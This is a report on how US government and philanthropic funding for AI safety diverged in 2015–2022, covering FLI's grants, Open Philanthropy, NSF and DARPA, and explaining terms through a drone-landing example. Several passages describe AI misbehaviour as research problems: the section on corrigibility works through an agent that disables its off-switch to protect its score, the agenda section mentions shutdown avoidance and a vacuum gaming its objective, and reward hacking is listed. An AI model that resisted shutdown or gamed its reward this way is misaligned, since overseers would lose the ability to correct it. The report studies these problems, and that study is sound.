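# How government and philanthropic funding for AI safety grew apart, 2015 to 2022

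## The funders and the technical terms

Between 2015 and 2022, several private and public American funders paid researchers to make artificial intelligence (AI) safe or trustworthy. The funders described this work in different terms, and the researchers they paid came to do the same. The Future of Life Institute asked for AI that was robust and beneficial. Open Philanthropy wrote about risks from advanced AI and funded work on alignment. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran one programme on explainable AI and another on assured autonomy. The National Science Foundation (NSF) joined with Amazon to fund research on fairness.

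Government-funded and philanthropically funded researchers may have used different terms because the funders chose the terms and the researchers adopted them to get funding. Or the researchers may already have belonged to separate fields, each with its own vocabulary, and each funder went to the field it knew. The problems they studied may also have been different. Choosing between these explanations requires some knowledge of how each funder picks its work and what the terms mean.

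This report covers mainly American programmes. Other governments and the AI companies also paid for safety research in these years, but that funding is outside the report's scope. Events after 2022 are included only where they show what became of a programme.

### The four funders

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit, founded in 2014, that works on large-scale risks from powerful technologies. It relies on donations and has a five-member governing board. According to FLI's *Finances* page, Elon Musk funded its first AI safety grants, and its largest gift by far came from the programmer Vitalik Buterin in 2021. Under the procedure in FLI's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), outside experts review grant proposals and a panel of scientists ranks them. FLI then advises a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that makes the payments.

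Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and it became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Most of its money in these years came from Tuna and Moskovitz, who have now given away more than $4 billion with its help, according to Coefficient Giving (2025). Programme officers, who are staff specialists in one field, find and investigate the grants. In 2016, both Tuna and Holden Karnofsky, then the executive director, also had to approve each grant. By March 2017 Open Philanthropy had relaxed this to a "50/40/10 rule". The two leaders had to understand and support at least half of an officer's grantmaking. Up to 40 per cent could be grants they could imagine supporting if they knew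 more, and up to 10 per cent was at the officer's discretion.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is part of the US Department of Defense and spends public money on technology for national security. It traces its origin to the Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957. In 2016 DARPA had about 220 government employees, including nearly 100 programme managers, who together oversaw about 250 programmes. Programme managers join from universities, companies or other agencies for three to five years. They define programmes, set milestones and track the teams that do the work. The agency's director and deputy director approve each new programme.

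The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the federal agency that pays for basic research across the sciences, with money from Congress. Its programme officers send proposals to outside experts, in a system NSF calls merit review. The officer then recommends to the head of the division whether to fund the proposal, according to NSF's *Merit Review* page in 2016. Amazon, the retail and cloud-computing company, was NSF's partner for the fairness programme.

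### What each funder asked of a researcher

Most of this money starts with a request for proposals (RFP), a public call that states what research a funder will pay for and how it will judge applications. NSF calls these solicitations, and DARPA calls them broad agency announcements.

Helen Toner, who managed Open Philanthropy's grant process at the time, explained in *Our Grantmaking So Far* that staff based decisions mainly on conversations and short documents, then wrote up the case for the grant themselves. An applicant didn't need a strong track record or a body of evidence, but did need to convince one well-informed officer. Open Philanthropy was willing to support work that was more than 90 per cent likely to fail if success would be valuable enough.

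The Future of Life Institute's philanthropic grants looked more like ordinary academic ones. Researchers submitted a summary of 300 to 500 words and, if invited, a full proposal of up to 15 pages. Applicants did not need academic credentials. In its *Grants F.A.Q* (2015), the institute warned them against recasting their usual research to fit the call. It also required yearly reports, after which a committee could end, reduce or increase a grant.

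Researchers applying to NSF usually choose their own question. NSF's standing programme in AI, Robust Intelligence, names broad areas such as machine learning and computer vision rather than specific problems. Experts in the proposal's field then review it, typically at least three of them under an earlier version of NSF's guidance. NSF's *How We Make Funding Decisions* lists two criteria: intellectual merit, meaning the proposal's potential to advance knowledge, and broader impacts, meaning its potential to benefit society. Applicants therefore have good reason to use terms the reviewers already use.

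At DARPA, the programme manager poses the question and teams compete to work on parts of it. Contracts set milestones, so a team might have 18 months to show that its drone can land in light rain. According to *The DARPA Model*, projects typically last four to six years and have well-defined metrics for success. That is a little hard to reconcile with DARPA's *Commitment to Small Businesses*, which says a programme typically ends when its manager leaves, since managers stay for three to five years. In either case, a team works towards goals that somebody else wrote, and it probably adopts the vocabulary too.

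At least one of the four funders wanted its research to differ from what the others funded. In its 2015 call for proposals, the Future of Life Institute told applicants that a good candidate for its funding would generally not be a good candidate for funding from NSF or DARPA, and vice versa, though it expected some overlap. This is good evidence of what the institute intended, but not of how the research turned out.

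### The terms, with a drone as the example

A drone that lands itself using a camera has to recognise a safe landing place, but nobody can write down what one looks like in every light and from every angle. Machine learning removes the need to write such rules by hand. NSF defines it as the study of algorithms and models that solve tasks by generalising from data. The usual model is a neural network, which consists of many connected units that each do a simple calculation. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on the sum, often after replacing a negative sum with zero. To train the network, engineers run it on many examples and adjust the weights until its outputs come close to the right ones. Engineers don't write the resulting rule themselves, and it can't easily be worked out from the weights.

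A **specification** is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, wrote landing rules for a simulated aircraft in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. Simplified, two of their examples are:

- ◇(pitch = 0 and altitude = 0): at some point the aircraft is on the ground with its nose level.
- □(distance along the runway ≤ 3,000 metres): the aircraft never runs past the end.

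**Formal verification** means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification. A proof can cover every starting point in some range, rather than the single landing covered by a test flight. Santa Cruz and Shoukry needed an exact account of what the camera records from each position, because the rules concern positions but the network receives pictures. They used geometry to calculate, for each pixel, whether the edge of the runway crosses it. They then rewrote that calculation as a second neural network, with weights set by hand, and joined it to the steering network. The combined network takes a position as input and outputs a steering command.

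Next they divided the range of positions into 4,096 small cubes. For each cube, they calculated how far the steering could differ from the steering at the centre before the aircraft might break the rule. An existing checking program then had to prove that the network stayed within that margin, which took an average of 76 seconds per cube. At that rate, checking all 4,096 cubes for a black-and-white picture of 16 by 16 pixels would take about three and a half days.

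The network passed, but the researchers checked a much narrower rule in this trial than "lands safely". The rule was that the aircraft must never enter one particular dangerous state, 200 metres up and steeply pitched, within 20 steps. The proof also assumes a camera without noise, and the researchers left wind for later work. The method is cautious, so a pass is a real guarantee but a failure may be a false alarm. NSF paid for this research, so the military programmes were not the only funders of formal verification.

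In the 2015 research agenda behind the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) grants, **validity** refers to whether a system that meets its specification is still free of unwanted behaviour. For example, the aircraft could satisfy both landing rules above and still hit a truck parked on the runway. FLI expressed verification as the question "Did I build the system right?" and validity as "Did I build the right system?"

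**Alignment** is close to validity but broader. It means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, including when it is much more capable than today's systems. *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) provides a small example of the difficulty. It describes software that picks an emergency landing spot for a drone over a city. The software rules out roads, cars and buildings. The researchers set hazard scores by hand for everything else: 0 for low vegetation, 1 for people, 2 for unidentified objects and 3 for trees. People score lower than trees because the drone comes down by parachute and a tree may hide anything. That is reasonable as far as it goes, but with all else equal the software would land the drone on people rather than on trees.

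When the number is wrong in a drone, somebody notices and changes it. People who work on alignment worry about systems so capable that nobody notices in time, or that resist correction. One approach is **value learning**, in which the system infers what people want from their behaviour or feedback, so that nobody has to write the goal down by hand. Success would not make the system good, as Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy points out in a post included in Coefficient Giving's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*. For example, a drone that delivers a bomb exactly where its operator wants it is well aligned with the operator.

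**Robustness** means behaving acceptably when inputs are unusual, shifted or chosen by an attacker. Guerin and colleagues altered 70 aerial photographs to imitate conditions such as fog, motion blur and faulty sensors. They then compared the hazard at the landing spot their software chose with the hazard of opening the parachute immediately. On unaltered images, the software's average gain in safety was 0.50 on a scale from −1 to 1. The gain fell to 0.33 in fog and 0.32 with motion blur, so the software was still safer than the parachute alone but lost about a third of its advantage.

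**Assurance**, a term from safety engineering, is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will be safe and work correctly. Engineers often set out the evidence in an **assurance case**, a structured argument that links each safety claim to what supports it. For the drone, a proof about its steering could be one piece of evidence and the fog tests another. According to DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* page, existing methods assume that a system stops learning once it is in service. If the drone kept learning, its evidence would go out of date. DARPA proposed "continual assurance", in which engineers give provisional approval at the design stage and software keeps checking and updating that approval in operation.

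Such checking needs a runtime monitor, a second program that checks the first during flight. The simplest monitor that Guerin and colleagues tried ran the network again, at full resolution, on a patch around each proposed landing spot. It rejected 82 per cent of the unsafe spots in unaltered images and 66 per cent in fog. With motion blur, it rejected 94 per cent of the unsafe spots but also half of the safe ones. They concluded that existing monitors were not yet robust enough for critical systems. *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021), by the same three researchers, had already argued that approval for drone flights over dense cities was very hard to get under current guidelines. Landing by camera alone is now technically feasible, according to *LARD 2.0* (2026). Assurance is lagging behind, and *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based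 Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and Carneiro, 2025) called aviation's safety requirements a major challenge.

Researchers who work on runtime monitoring also use competing terms. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways to detect when a landing camera's network becomes unreliable. Safety engineers check whether the aircraft is inside its "operational design domain", the conditions its designers planned for. Machine-learning researchers check whether an image is "out of distribution", or unlike the training data. Others look for inputs "out of model scope", which the network will get wrong even if they look ordinary. Dario and colleagues found that these lines of work had "largely evolved in isolation". Because this split is between research communities rather than funders, it gives some reason to doubt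 that money alone produced the different vocabularies.

**Explainable AI** covers methods that give a system's user understandable reasons for its outputs. If the drone rejects an empty field, a useful explanation might highlight a shadow that the network had classed as a road, and the operator could then overrule the drone. **Interpretability** is the study of how a trained model produces its outputs, often by examining its internal workings. It is used more often by researchers than by operators. Those workings are hard to turn into safety rules. Dario and colleagues describe rules about the values of individual units as opaque and uninformative for system safety.

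**Fairness**, in machine learning, is the requirement that a system's decisions or errors not disadvantage particular groups or individuals. Suppose the drone's training photographs included very few wheelchair users. The network might then miss them more often than it misses people on foot, but its average accuracy would hardly change because wheelchair users are few. Neither a proof about the runway nor a fog test would reveal the problem. To correct it, the designers first have to choose among several competing formulas for fairness. They could require the network to miss the same share of people in every group, or require its reports of a person to be equally reliable for every group. Adjusting the network to meet one requirement can make it violate the other.

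## The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants

FLI was the first of these funders to issue a call for proposals on AI safety, in January 2015. Government and philanthropic funders did not yet use very different vocabularies. The research agenda behind FLI's grants covers software proofs, hacking and autonomous weapons as well as machines more intelligent than people, and it cites two DARPA programmes as examples of useful work.

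### From a conference to 37 grants

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January 2015, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and FLI, paid for it, and 79 people took part. On 11 January FLI published an open letter. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it by then, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. By the end of the year the letter had about 8,600 signatures, according to FLI's 2015 annual report, *Making a Difference*.

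The Future of Life Institute's short letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommended research to make AI "robust and beneficial", meaning that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Almost anyone could agree with that goal. The signatories included Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to keep superintelligent AI safe.

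Four days after the letter came out, Elon Musk gave $10 million for a grants programme (CSER, 2015). FLI called for applications the same month, offering about $6 million of the money. Most of it was for research projects of up to three years, at roughly $100,000 to $500,000 each. FLI also offered up to $1.5 million for a research centre on AI policy. Applicants had until 1 March to send a summary, and those who passed this stage had until 17 May to send a full proposal.

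Nearly 300 applicants asked for about $105 million. FLI announced 37 winners on 1 July, about one applicant in eight. Open Philanthropy, whose staff followed the review closely, was happy with the panel's decisions but thought the process was rushed. FLI had told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the two rounds, and Open Philanthropy suspected that this was partly due to the pressure to keep budgets small. It thought the same pressure might explain why few of the winners worked on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. That gap was unlucky in hindsight, because today's most capable systems are based on deep learning.

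### How much money there was

The published totals for the grants differ. The Future of Life Institute's July 2015 announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, gives about $7 million. The annual report gives $7.1 million, but the individual grants it lists add up to $6.70 million. The institute's later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million.

Musk's share of this round was capped at $6 million, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, for a total of $7.19 million, so the two higher figures probably describe the money available. The $6.70 million is what FLI recommended for the 37 projects. FLI paid in yearly instalments and could cut or end a grant after each report, so $6.5 million may be what the researchers received, but that is a guess.

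Open Philanthropy contributed partly because it thought $6 million would leave good proposals unfunded. The other reason was that Musk had required FLI to spend $2 million of his money a year for three years, so any one-year or two-year project would leave some of it unspent. About eight of the 37 projects were below the funding line when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute.

Open Philanthropy provided about a sixth of the money, but its influence on the grants was greater than that share. Dario Amodei, one of its technical advisers, joined the review panel and argued for 11 first-round proposals that Open Philanthropy believes would otherwise have been rejected. Ten advanced to the next round, and four won grants.

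### What the call asked for

FLI took the call's four computer science headings (verification, validity, security and control) from its research agenda, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which first circulated in January 2015. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the agenda with Daniel Dewey, then at Oxford, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and FLI's president. Each heading appears twice in the agenda, once for near-term systems and once for AI that outperforms people at most mental tasks.

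Verification means proving a statement of the form "if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ". In the near term, the proof could be about a self-driving car, but for the long term Russell and his co-authors were considering machines that rewrite their own software. Such a machine might need to prove that its new version is trustworthy. Under Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system strong enough to express basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so the machine can't prove in the obvious way that a successor with the same reasoning is trustworthy.

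Validity covers what can go wrong even when the proof is correct. φ may be false in the real world, or ψ may be the wrong requirement. The agenda gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will dump the same dirt and clean it up again, forever. The designers should have asked for a clean floor. Nobody can prove that a requirement is the right one, because "desirable" has no formal definition to check it against. For very capable systems, the agenda suggested value learning.

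Security means stopping outsiders from manipulating a system and, in the long term, building secure "containers" for AI that might itself do harm. Control is the ability to correct a system after it starts running, or, in the agenda's words, "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" A near-term example is a self-driving car that returns control to its driver. The long-term worry is that a capable machine will avoid shutdown because it can't finish its task once it is off.

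"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" cited DARPA's HACMS programme, on military software with mathematical guarantees, under verification, and its SAFE programme, on secure computers, under security. The agenda's four terms therefore covered some work that DARPA already funded as well as work that hardly anyone funded.

FLI's call differed from DARPA's work more in its priorities than in its headings. FLI said it would give priority to research that could keep AI robust and beneficial even when AI greatly exceeded current capabilities. Researchers could work on advanced AI directly, or on a near-term problem whose solution was likely to be an important first step. FLI wanted to fund research that would otherwise go undone because it was long-term, speculative or outside the mainstream, so it expected good candidates for its grants to be poor candidates for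 NSF or DARPA funding.

### The 37 projects

The table sorts the projects by main subject, though several could go in more than one row.

| Main subject | Projects | Amount | Lead researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human values and ethics in AI systems | 7 | $1.36m | Conitzer, Evans, Ouyang, Rossi, Russell, Sotala, Weld |
| Machine learning with unfamiliar or hostile inputs | 5 | $0.81m | Dietterich, Li, Liang, Rubinstein, Ziebart |
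| Oversight and stability of advanced AI | 5 | $0.65m | Christiano, Fallenstein, Herd, Steunebrink, Weller |
| Proofs and guarantees | 4 | $0.59m | Aiken, Ermon, Kumar, Platzer |
| Interacting AI systems and markets | 2 | $0.40m | Parkes, Wellman |
| Explanation | 1 | $0.20m | Veloso |
| Law, policy, economics and professional ethics | 5 | $1.96m | Asaro, Bostrom, Roff, Webb, Wooldridge |
| Forecasting and research strategy | 4 | $0.29m | Baum, Cotton-Barratt, Grace, Selman |
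| Teaching and meetings | 4 | $0.45m | Salamon, Steinhardt, Vardi, Wallach |

The 24 technical projects in the first six rows received about 60 per cent of the money, although FLI had expected computer science to take about half. Teaching and meetings received 7 per cent instead of the expected 15. The largest grant by far, $1.5 million, went to Nick Bostrom at Oxford for a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre on AI policy.

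Only about a third of the published project summaries mention AI that matches or surpasses people in general ability. The others are about cars, robots, financial markets or the machine learning of the time. FLI's rule allowed near-term work, but the list is still more conventional than one would expect from a call for proposals that mentioned speculative and non-mainstream research.

### Learning what people want

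The largest project grant, $342,727, went to Russell for work on value learning. The standard method was inverse reinforcement learning. A program records a person's actions and, on the assumption that the person is acting well, calculates which reward function (a scoring rule for outcomes) would make those actions the best ones.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, pointed out two flaws in standard inverse reinforcement learning. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring that person coffee, not to seek coffee for itself. An efficient demonstration is also often a poor lesson, because someone who makes a quick cup doesn't show the robot where the spare coffee is.

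Their alternative is a game between a human and a robot. In each round both players see the state of the world, s, and choose actions, a_H and a_R. Both then receive the same reward:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

The parameter θ stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only the possible values of θ and their probabilities. Since the robot's score is the human's reward, the robot gains by learning about θ and the human gains by teaching the robot.

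In one of their examples, a human and a robot make office supplies. The human values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items in any mix, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, a very slight preference for staples. A human who thinks only about the first step makes two staples, worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02. The robot concludes that θ is somewhere below 0.5, acts on the average of 0.25 and makes 90 staples, worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot infers that the human likes both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 in the first step but gains 4.1 in the second.

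For any θ, two staples followed by 90 staples are worth 92(1 − θ), while the even mix is worth 1 + 50 = 51. The even mix is therefore better when θ is between 41/92 (about 0.45) and, by symmetry, 51/92 (about 0.55). A human who demonstrated the best immediate action would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the game reduces to a planning problem for a single decision-maker. Cooperative games with private information are generally extremely hard to solve, but this one is easier because θ is the only private information. The robot needs to track only the current state and its own beliefs about θ.

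They then ran simulations on a grid, using 500 random sets of preferences. A simulated human steered for the first half of each run, and the robot acted alone for the second half. In one example, a human who went straight to the best spot and stayed there taught the robot little except where that spot was. A human who also visited the other good area taught it much more about the human's preferences. Across all runs, robots that had a teacher lost less reward than robots that had only watched an expert. The robots learned best when they expected the human to be competent but not perfect, because a robot that expects perfection can't distinguish between the many goals that would lead to the same path.

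No real people took part in these tests. The optimal solution also assumes that the human and the robot can agree on their strategies in advance, which the researchers called "clearly infeasible in reality". Later work made the method faster. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports solutions to larger games, including a cooking task, but describes value alignment in the real world as still far off. Another follow-up, inverse reward design, treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence of what the designer meant. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that this made undesirable behaviour less likely in experiments.

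The 2016 paper, a central one on value learning, is some evidence against the idea that FLI and DARPA were funding different research. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thanked both funders in the acknowledgements, and Hadfield-Menell also had an NSF fellowship, so the paper had support from a philanthropic funder and two government agencies. The acknowledgements don't show which money paid for what.

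### Keeping people in charge

Benja Fallenstein of MIRI received $250,000, partly for work on "corrigible" agents, which don't resist when their programmers try to correct them. A machine can resist without a survival instinct. Suppose it would get 10 points for finishing its task and none if someone switches it off first, and it estimates a 30 per cent chance of being switched off. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 7 points on average. If disabling the switch loses it 1 point, it can expect 9 by doing so, and a machine that maximises points will therefore disable the switch.

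The designers could award 10 points for a shutdown too. The machine would then leave the switch alone, but would have no reason to keep it working. If they awarded 12 points, the machine would have a reason to provoke a shutdown.

Fallenstein planned to study such problems in toy models. The proposal compared this to the work of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who wrote down the mathematics of rockets in 1903, long before anyone could launch one into space. The proposal also covered agents that are part of the world they reason about, and cooperation between agents.

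Little of MIRI's first-year output was about corrigibility. Most of the MIRI papers on the Future of Life Institute's results page are about the foundations of reasoning, such as how a program should assign probabilities to logical statements. Jessica Taylor of MIRI wrote about corrigibility in a forum post. The published paper on the page that comes closest to the topic is *Safely Interruptible Agents* by Stuart Armstrong of Oxford and Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind. MIRI also co-hosted a 22-day series of talks and workshops in 2016. More than 50 people from 25 institutions attended, including Russell.

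Paul Christiano, then a graduate student at Berkeley, received $50,000 to study human oversight. He reasoned that a system is safer if a person approves every decision, but that this gets slower and more expensive as the system becomes more capable. He proposed a system that does what its operator would have done if present. A purchasing system, for example, would predict whether its operator would approve an order and act on the prediction. Christiano noted that the system may predict wrongly, and that some tasks are too complex for the operator to judge without help.

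FLI's results page lists no paper by Christiano. In 2017, however, he and others published *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which describes a method with a related aim. People compare pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour, a network learns a reward function from their choices, and the system trains on that reward. It is unclear whether the FLI grant contributed to this work.

### Unknown unknowns

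Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, a mainstream AI researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, received $200,000. In the Future of Life Institute's announcement, he divided the history of AI into three stages. Early programs played games like chess, with complete information about the world. From the 1980s, researchers used probability to handle "known unknowns", which designers had foreseen. His project was about "unknown unknowns", which designers hadn't thought of. For example, the designers of a drone that lands itself would plan for wind, but probably not for a funfair on the landing field.

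Dietterich's team planned to build on a technique called conformal prediction. Suppose a network sorts aerial photographs into fields, roads and roofs. Engineers first run it on photographs they have already labelled and score how badly the correct label fits each one. They set a cutoff so that 95 per cent of these scores fall at or below it. For a new photograph, they score every possible label in the same way and keep those at or below the cutoff. The resulting set contains the right label about 95 per cent of the time.

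But this holds only if the new photographs are like the old ones, and a photograph of a funfair has no correct label. The team wanted to add scores from anomaly detectors, programs that flag unusual data. A system that plans its own actions would first rule out unsafe outcomes and then pursue its goal, and it would ask a person for help in situations it could not handle.

One of the team's papers, by Siddiqui and colleagues, is about how many examples a program needs to detect rare patterns. Dietterich also took the subject to a wider audience in his February 2016 presidential address, "Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence", and at a White House workshop on safe AI that June. The problem is much the same one that machine-learning researchers call "out of distribution" and safety engineers describe as leaving the operational design domain, so it wasn't unique to philanthropically funded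 work.

### Two projects close to DARPA's interests

André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University received $200,000 to make it easier to verify AI in cars, aircraft and robots. His software, KeYmaera, proves statements about machines that combine a computer's decisions with physical motion. A simple case is a car that must stop before an obstacle. If the car is moving at speed v and can brake at rate b, it needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, which is 75 metres at 30 metres per second if it can slow by 6 metres per second every second. A safe controller may speed up only if the car will still have room to stop when the controller next makes a decision. The proof must also cover every instant between decisions. It holds for any program that chooses the acceleration and obeys this rule, so the program could be a trained neural network.

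Platzer had already used KeYmaera to analyse ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, but the proofs took a lot of work. The grant was meant to reduce that work so that more engineers would use such proofs. According to FLI's results page, he made major contributions to a newer version, KeYmaera X, whose source code is public. The page also lists a paper by Nathan Fulton and Platzer on proof certificates, which would let others check a proof independently.

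Manuela Veloso, also at Carnegie Mellon, received $200,000 for work on robots that explain their choices. She worked with mobile service robots called CoBots and with small drones. Her team planned to search the robots' logs of sensor readings and actions for the reasons behind a choice. A person could then ask why a robot had taken a route, and correct the robot if the reason was bad. The team had to allow for unreliable sensors and for several robots working together. Two papers from 2016 are about "verbalization", in which a robot describes its experience in words.

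DARPA soon funded research on both subjects. Its Explainable AI programme had much the same aim as Veloso's project. Its Assured Autonomy programme, on the safety of machines in which a trained component helps control motion, was very close to Platzer's proposal. Under FLI's rule of thumb, neither subject should have been a good candidate for DARPA funding. FLI may have been right in 2015, before DARPA started these programmes, and it had said that some overlap was inevitable. But for at least these two projects, the funders' reasons differed more than the research they funded.

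### What Open Philanthropy made of the results

Open Philanthropy reviewed the projects in its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), after they had run for a year and a half. By FLI's count, the grants had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers, and grantees had organised or attended 87 workshops. These numbers measure activity more than progress, and the number of peer-reviewed papers looks too high, because the 43 publications listed on FLI's results page include working papers and technical reports, one of them from 2013.

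Dewey, who had helped FLI run the call and had since joined Open Philanthropy, thought four projects particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine others looked good enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and they probably wouldn't have happened without FLI. Eight grants had gone to people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. These people were fairly likely to have done similar work anyway. Open Philanthropy probably wouldn't have funded the six projects on policy and strategy. It approved of two grants for training programmes, which it had since begun to fund directly.

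Those groups cover at most 29 of the 37 projects. Open Philanthropy named few of the projects, hadn't studied them in depth and had little confidence in its ratings. Of the eight projects that its own money had probably made possible, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

The review was not independent, since Open Philanthropy had paid for part of the programme, Dewey had co-written the research agenda, and FLI's staff read the review before publication. This makes its criticism more believable than its praise. The main criticism was that some proposals might address AI safety only in name, while the researchers continued with work they would have done anyway.

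If some researchers changed their vocabulary to suit a funder without changing their research, that would support the view that funding helped to create the different vocabularies. The evidence is weak, because Open Philanthropy gave no examples or numbers. But the worry is plausible, because many of the grants were too small for a professor to change direction easily. Many of the three-year projects had about $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy estimated was less than the cost of one graduate student.

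FLI had kept $4 million of Musk's gift for whichever areas turned out to be most promising. It held a second competition in 2018 and awarded about $2 million to ten projects. This time it concentrated on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks as well as people can. A proposal about service robots or collision avoidance would have been much harder to justify than in 2015, so the second competition was further from DARPA's interests than the first.

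## The first US government responses, 2015 and 2016

On 28 August 2015, eight weeks after the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced its grants, NSF published *Self-Monitoring and Self-Assessing Intelligent Systems Research* (2015), a Dear Colleague Letter inviting research on AI systems that "behave as intended". Such letters draw researchers' attention to a subject. This one applied to Robust Intelligence, NSF's standing AI programme.

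### What NSF asked for

Researchers usually judged a system by its average score, such as the share of images it labelled correctly. NSF thought such scores gave a very incomplete picture of how useful a system would be in the real world. A drone's network might recognise 95 per cent of landing fields but give no warning when it is looking at one of the other 5 per cent. NSF wanted systems that recognise their own limits, predict their own breakdowns and act accordingly, even when a sensor fails or an attacker tampers with the inputs. With the landing drone as an example, its five topics were:

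- **Measures of uncertainty:** the drone estimates how likely it is to be wrong about this particular field.
- **Self-diagnosis:** it works out that the blur comes from a dirty lens and not from fog.
- **Behaviour after deployment:** its engineers can keep it safe once it is in service, perhaps while it is still learning.
- **Self-inspection and self-repair:** it finds the faulty camera and switches to a spare.
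- **Changing course when something is wrong:** it stops choosing landing spots and returns control to the operator.

"Behave as intended" is close to the wording of FLI's open letter, which called for AI systems that "do what we want them to do". But NSF mostly wanted machines to correct themselves, while FLI's research agenda also covered how people could correct a machine that might resist. A self-check can only compare a machine's behaviour with the goal its designers wrote down. The robot vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt and collects it again would pass, because it is doing what its designers told it to do. NSF did not mention machines more capable than people.

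The letter came with no new money, and NSF described it as "neither a special competition nor a new program". Proposals competed with all the others in Robust Intelligence for the same budget, and NSF could return without review any that didn't fit that programme. There is therefore no separate total for grants made in response to the letter, which would look like any other Robust Intelligence grants unless the researchers mentioned it. NSF may still have encouraged some applicants by stating that the subject was in scope, but budget figures wouldn't show that effect.

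### Where the wording came from

Hector Munoz-Avila was one of the two NSF officers listed as contacts in the letter. According to Open Philanthropy, he contacted Stuart Russell partly because of FLI's open letter, and Russell argued for language similar to that of FLI's call for proposals. Open Philanthropy wasn't sure whether the call for proposals also influenced his decision to contact Russell.

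This account is believable but second-hand. Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, had written the FLI agenda with Russell, so he was well placed to know. But Open Philanthropy had an interest in finding that the grants programme it had helped fund was influential, and it didn't identify which phrases were Russell's. NSF gave a different reason for the letter, growing interest among Robust Intelligence researchers, though both explanations could be true.

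If the account is right, a researcher supplied some of the funder's vocabulary, which complicates the idea that researchers simply adopted funders' terms. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics like Russell might have somewhat more influence over NSF's and DARPA's calls than it had expected.

Its evidence about DARPA was much weaker. It believed that the agency's Explainable AI programme might be related to the interest and press coverage around FLI's call, but said it had no specific information about a causal connection. There is some reason to doubt a connection, because explanation was a minor subject in FLI's programme. It was not one of the four computer science headings, and only one of the 37 projects, Manuela Veloso's, was mainly about it. General publicity about the dangers of AI could still have made it easier to win approval for a programme on understanding AI, but that is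 also speculation.

### The White House workshop

In May 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy announced a series of public workshops on AI. The one on safety took place on 28 June at Carnegie Mellon University. The university's announcement, *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016), gave the example of a self-driving car going through roadworks on a rainy night. The organisers asked how AI researchers, application developers and "the assurance community" could work together productively. They evidently already saw AI researchers and assurance engineers as separate groups, before DARPA had a programme on assured autonomy.

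Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) lists as speakers Veloso and Thomas Dietterich, who both had FLI grants, and officials from DARPA, NSF and IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Veloso spoke in the same session as John Launchbury of DARPA. Richard Mallah of FLI and Dario Amodei, then at Google, spoke at a technical meeting the day before. This is better evidence of contact between people around FLI and DARPA than anything Open Philanthropy offered, although speaking at the same event doesn't show that anyone changed a programme.

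The White House also asked the public for comments and received 161. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces extracts from those on safety. Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford proposed four topics on which research could start immediately:

- **Scalable oversight:** keeping a system on course when people can give it little feedback.
- **Interruptibility:** removing its incentive to resist being stopped.
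- **Reward hacking:** preventing it from finding unintended shortcuts to a high score.
- **Value learning:** the subject of Russell's FLI project.

The institute cited Paul Christiano's work and the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, so research connected with FLI's grants was reaching officials about a year after the awards.

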